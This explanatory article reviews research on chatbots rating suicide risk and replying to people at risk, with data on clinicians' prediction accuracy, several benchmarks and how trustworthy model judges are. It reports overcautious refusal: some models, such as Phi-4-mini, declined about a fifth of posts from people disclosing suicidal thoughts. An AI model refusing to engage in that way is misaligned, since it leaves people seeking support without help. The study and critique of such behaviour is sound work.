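
In the abstract of their 2026 review, Elbarbary and colleagues report "systematic risk severity underestimation" across all the studies they included, but their own text contradicts this. Only about five of the 11 studies evaluated how accurately chatbots rate risk, and one of the others was a protocol with no results. They also describe errors in both directions for the veterans, write that GPT-4 "exaggerated" Jane's suicidal ideation and psychache, and note that GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that ChatGPT-3.5 gave low ratings of attempt risk in the 2023 studies and underrated the most acute veteran.

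Another 2026 review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, errs in the opposite direction by citing the 2023 comparison as an example of language models matching or outperforming mental health professionals. ChatGPT-3.5 did not match the professionals on attempt risk, and the study could not show that either model outperformed them.

No study has established why ChatGPT-3.5 rated Jane's risk of attempting suicide so low. Elbarbary and colleagues suggest that chatbots' estimates tend towards the average because descriptions of extreme risk are rare in the text they learn from. That might explain ChatGPT-3.5's nearly constant rating of the veterans, but not GPT-4o's ratings, which were close to the top of the scale. Lauderdale and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their training, which the companies keep secret.

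The wording of the task may also have affected the results. GPT-3.5 gave low ratings when asked how likely Jane was to attempt suicide, but raised too many false alarms when asked to sort journal entries by risk. The two studies used different versions of the model, instructions, scales and texts, so it is impossible to tell from their results which difference mattered. To find out, researchers would have to give one version of the model the same vignettes and change one feature of the task at a time. The question may never be settled, because OpenAI has withdrawn the version of ChatGPT that rated Jane in 2023.

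## Does a rating close to the professionals' show that a chatbot is accurate or safe?

A rating that matches the professionals' is only as accurate as theirs. Jane is fictional, so nobody can check ratings of her against an outcome, but researchers have followed real patients to see whether those rated as high-risk by clinicians later attempted suicide. The clinicians predicted attempts better than chance, though only slightly better in some settings.

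### How well clinicians predict attempts

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 2,577 clinicians carried out structured suicide risk assessments with 89,957 patients between 2019 and 2023, rating each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. A research team then searched the health records for emergency visits that hospitals had coded as suicide attempts. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) gives the results as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

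| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of best statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

To see what an AUC of 0.60 means in practice, suppose that clinicians sort 1,000 emergency patients into just two groups, high risk and lower risk. They put 50% of the patients who will attempt suicide in the high-risk group, and 30% of those who won't. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the shares that the clinicians place correctly:

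AUC = (0.50 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.60

At the attempt rate in the table, 24 of the 1,000 patients would attempt suicide within 90 days. The clinicians would have put 12 of them in the high-risk group, along with 293 patients who made no attempt. About 4% of the high-risk group would attempt suicide, compared with 1.7% of everyone else.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022), a study of 1,818 people who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems, had similar results. The clinicians' AUC was 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months.

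These figures may understate clinicians' accuracy. Hospital records miss attempts that did not lead to an emergency visit. Clinicians also act on their ratings, and if treatment prevents an attempt, a correct rating of high risk counts as a false alarm. But clinicians also have poor information to work with. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies that had followed people over time. They found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only weakly and that prediction had not improved in 50 years, as *Interpersonal theory of suicide* recounts.

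The last column of the table shows that the clinicians had gathered more useful information than their overall ratings reflected. The statistical models used only the 87 items clinicians had recorded during the same assessments. These models are not chatbots, so their results don't show how well GPT-4 would predict attempts, but they do show a problem with using agreement as a measure of accuracy. A chatbot that reproduced the clinicians' ratings exactly would have had an AUC of 0.60 in the emergency department. To match the best model, it would have had to disagree with the clinicians often.

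### Does burdensomeness predict attempts?

The versions of Jane's case differ only in perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness, so it matters whether these two factors predict attempts in real patients. According to the interpersonal theory, they should when combined with the capability for suicide. *Interpersonal theory of suicide* tested this with 308 patients from 13 German hospitals, all admitted for severe suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. The researchers obtained complete information on attempts over the following year for 175 patients, 43 of whom had made at least one.

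Burdensomeness alone predicted suicide attempts, although the combination of the three factors did not. A patient whose burdensomeness score was one standard deviation higher had about 2.3 times the odds of an attempt. The AUC was 0.73, which the researchers considered no better than that of traditional risk factors such as depression and hopelessness. Patients who attempted suicide also had higher thwarted belongingness on average, but it added nothing to the prediction once the model included burdensomeness.

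GPT-4 gave more weight to Jane's burdensomeness than the professionals did. Even if that difference was more than chance, it brought GPT-4 closer to what happened to the German patients. The German study is limited, because 43% of the patients dropped out of the analysis and all the patients were much more seriously ill than Jane. Still, it is an example of how a model could differ more from the professionals without becoming less accurate.

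### Why professional judgement is still a useful yardstick

Checking a chatbot's ratings against patients' later suicide attempts would be very expensive. At the outpatient rate of 0.12%, researchers would have to follow about 83,000 patients for 90 days to observe 100 attempts, and by then the company might have replaced the chatbot. Professionals can rate a vignette in minutes, and researchers can reuse those ratings to evaluate each new model.

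Professional judgement also influences what care people receive, so a large departure from it, like ChatGPT-3.5's in 2023, is worth knowing about. But when GPT-4 and the professionals differ by only a few tenths of a point, the professionals' ratings are too uncertain to show which is better.

### Rating a reply and writing one

Even an accurate rating would not show that a chatbot is safe for a person at risk to talk to. Someone in distress may never ask for a rating or mention suicide directly. The chatbot has to notice the signs, ask about them and reply in a way that helps.

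In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise a good reply to a suicidal client. They used a standard test for people who work with such clients. It has 24 client remarks, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician, and test-takers rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each took the test three times in mid-2024.

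All three chatbots rated the replies more generously than a panel of suicide experts did, by an average of 0.86 points for ChatGPT, 0.73 for Gemini and 0.61 for Claude. But they ranked the replies in a similar order, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.96. The overall score adds up the differences from the experts' ratings, so a lower score is better. Claude scored 36.7, better than the 41.0 of master's-level counsellors after training in an earlier study. ChatGPT scored 45.7, compared with 55.7 for a group of Italian psychiatrists. A model could therefore score better than many professionals and still consistently rate replies too generously.

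McBain and colleagues point out that "serving as referee is not the same as active engagement". Their second 2025 study, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, examined chatbots' own answers to 30 questions. Across 9,000 answers, the chatbots responded appropriately when the risk was very low or very high, but did little to distinguish between the levels in the middle.

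### Does recognising the risk lead to a safer reply?

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, replied to single posts from three collections, including about 1,500 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking signs of distress or giving incorrect information. Without special instructions, the models made at least one fault in 18% to 64% of their replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model.

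The researchers then told the models which signs of suicide risk a classifier had found in each post. For the Reddit posts, these were signs from the interpersonal theory, such as burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness. With this information, the share of replies with faults rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 39% to 57%.

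Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They told the models how to acknowledge what the person had said, check on their immediate safety and direct them to human help. With these instructions and no labels, only 3% of GPT-4o mini's replies to the Reddit posts had faults. Across the eight models and three collections, the share of faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the instructions and the checklist both emphasise responding to signs of danger.

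Some models also refused to engage, including Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which refused about a fifth of the Reddit posts. Refusal makes sense when someone asks for dangerous information, but people who disclose suicidal thoughts are usually looking for support. In two small models, Goel and colleagues found and suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, but faults became more common in five of six comparisons.

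### Asking questions over a longer conversation

Several evaluations in 2025 and 2026 used longer conversations, in which a person can reveal more with each message. In these evaluations, chatbots often sounded supportive but asked too few questions.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client sent seven messages, each disclosing a different risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The therapists coded the model's 829 replies without an automated judge.

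OLMo-2 nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. By the seventh message, it was about one-sixth as likely to do so as after the first. Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from a person who is disclosing more and more risk, which could feel like rejection. However, the number of risk factors always increased with the length of the conversation. Without comparison conversations on a harmless subject, it is hard to know whether the model was reacting to the risk or would have invited fewer replies anyway.

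VERA-MH, an open evaluation from the mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated users instead of therapists. A judge model checks whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, directs the user to human care, is supportive and stays within its limits as an AI. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 such conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the judge found that the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, and rated this as potentially very harmful.

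*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in their instructions and reasoning settings. Each configuration held 200 conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients. The cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and some involved no risk. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the suicide cases, at 96.4.

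Exploring risk was again the weak point. The average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring risk, where the lowest-scoring configuration got 22.1. The leading models did well on both. K-Bench averages many items, whereas VERA-MH rates each area by the most serious fault in the conversation, so their results differ less than they may seem to.

Settings that might be expected to help made little difference on average. Instructions to act therapeutically raised the risk score by 0.11 points, and extra reasoning lowered it by 0.58. But some weaker models improved a lot with the instructions, including a small IBM model that gained nearly 18 points. This fits the improvement Goel and colleagues found with their clinicians' instructions, since many of the models they tested were also small.

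### How far can the automated scores be trusted?

Both VERA-MH and K-Bench use a language model as the judge, because clinicians could not read thousands of conversations each time a company releases a new chatbot. The researchers had clinicians rate a sample of conversations and compared the judge's ratings with the clinicians' consensus, usually their most common rating.

| Evaluation | What was compared | Clinicians with each other | Judge with clinicians' consensus |
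|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Safety ratings, corrected for chance (1 = perfect) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| K-Bench | All scored items | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| K-Bench | Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |

The judges' agreement figures are higher than the clinicians', but the judges were compared with a consensus and the clinicians with each other. A consensus is easier to match than a single colleague because it smooths out individual clinicians' unusual ratings. If two clinicians each match the consensus 80% of the time, and their departures from it are independent, they both match it only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). That is close to the 65.7% in the bottom row, so the judge's 77.5% may be no better than an ordinary clinician's result. Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding the judge to the group of clinicians as another rater. Agreement in the enlarged group was 0.76, almost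 the same as without the judge.

The bottom row also matters for the 2023 comparison with professionals. Of the judgements that Vowels and colleagues compared, clinicians agreed least about the severity of suicide risk, which is also the closest to what Levkovich and Elyoseph asked the models to rate. Clinicians agreed far more often about whether a chatbot had responded well, so its behaviour may be easier to assess reliably than its risk ratings.

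A model can agree with clinicians overall and still miss serious problems. In VERA-MH, the four judge models identified between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful category, so the weakest judge missed nearly a quarter of them. The clinicians had trouble with this category too. Their most common disagreement was between one who considered the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another who saw a high potential for harm.

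The simulated users are another source of error. Clinicians rated the way they communicated as only somewhat realistic, with a median of 3 out of 5. When a clinician's rating of a user's risk differed from the level the designers intended, it was nearly always lower. For K-Bench, the researchers compared simulated patients with real people who had talked to a mental health chatbot and found that the two groups used similar language. But the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison did not test whether the simulated suicidal patients were realistic.

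Neither evaluation followed people to see whether they sought help or came to harm. K-Bench also tested models through the interface that companies sell to developers. Consumer products such as ChatGPT may add memory, content filters or local crisis information, so the same model could behave better or worse there than it did in the test.
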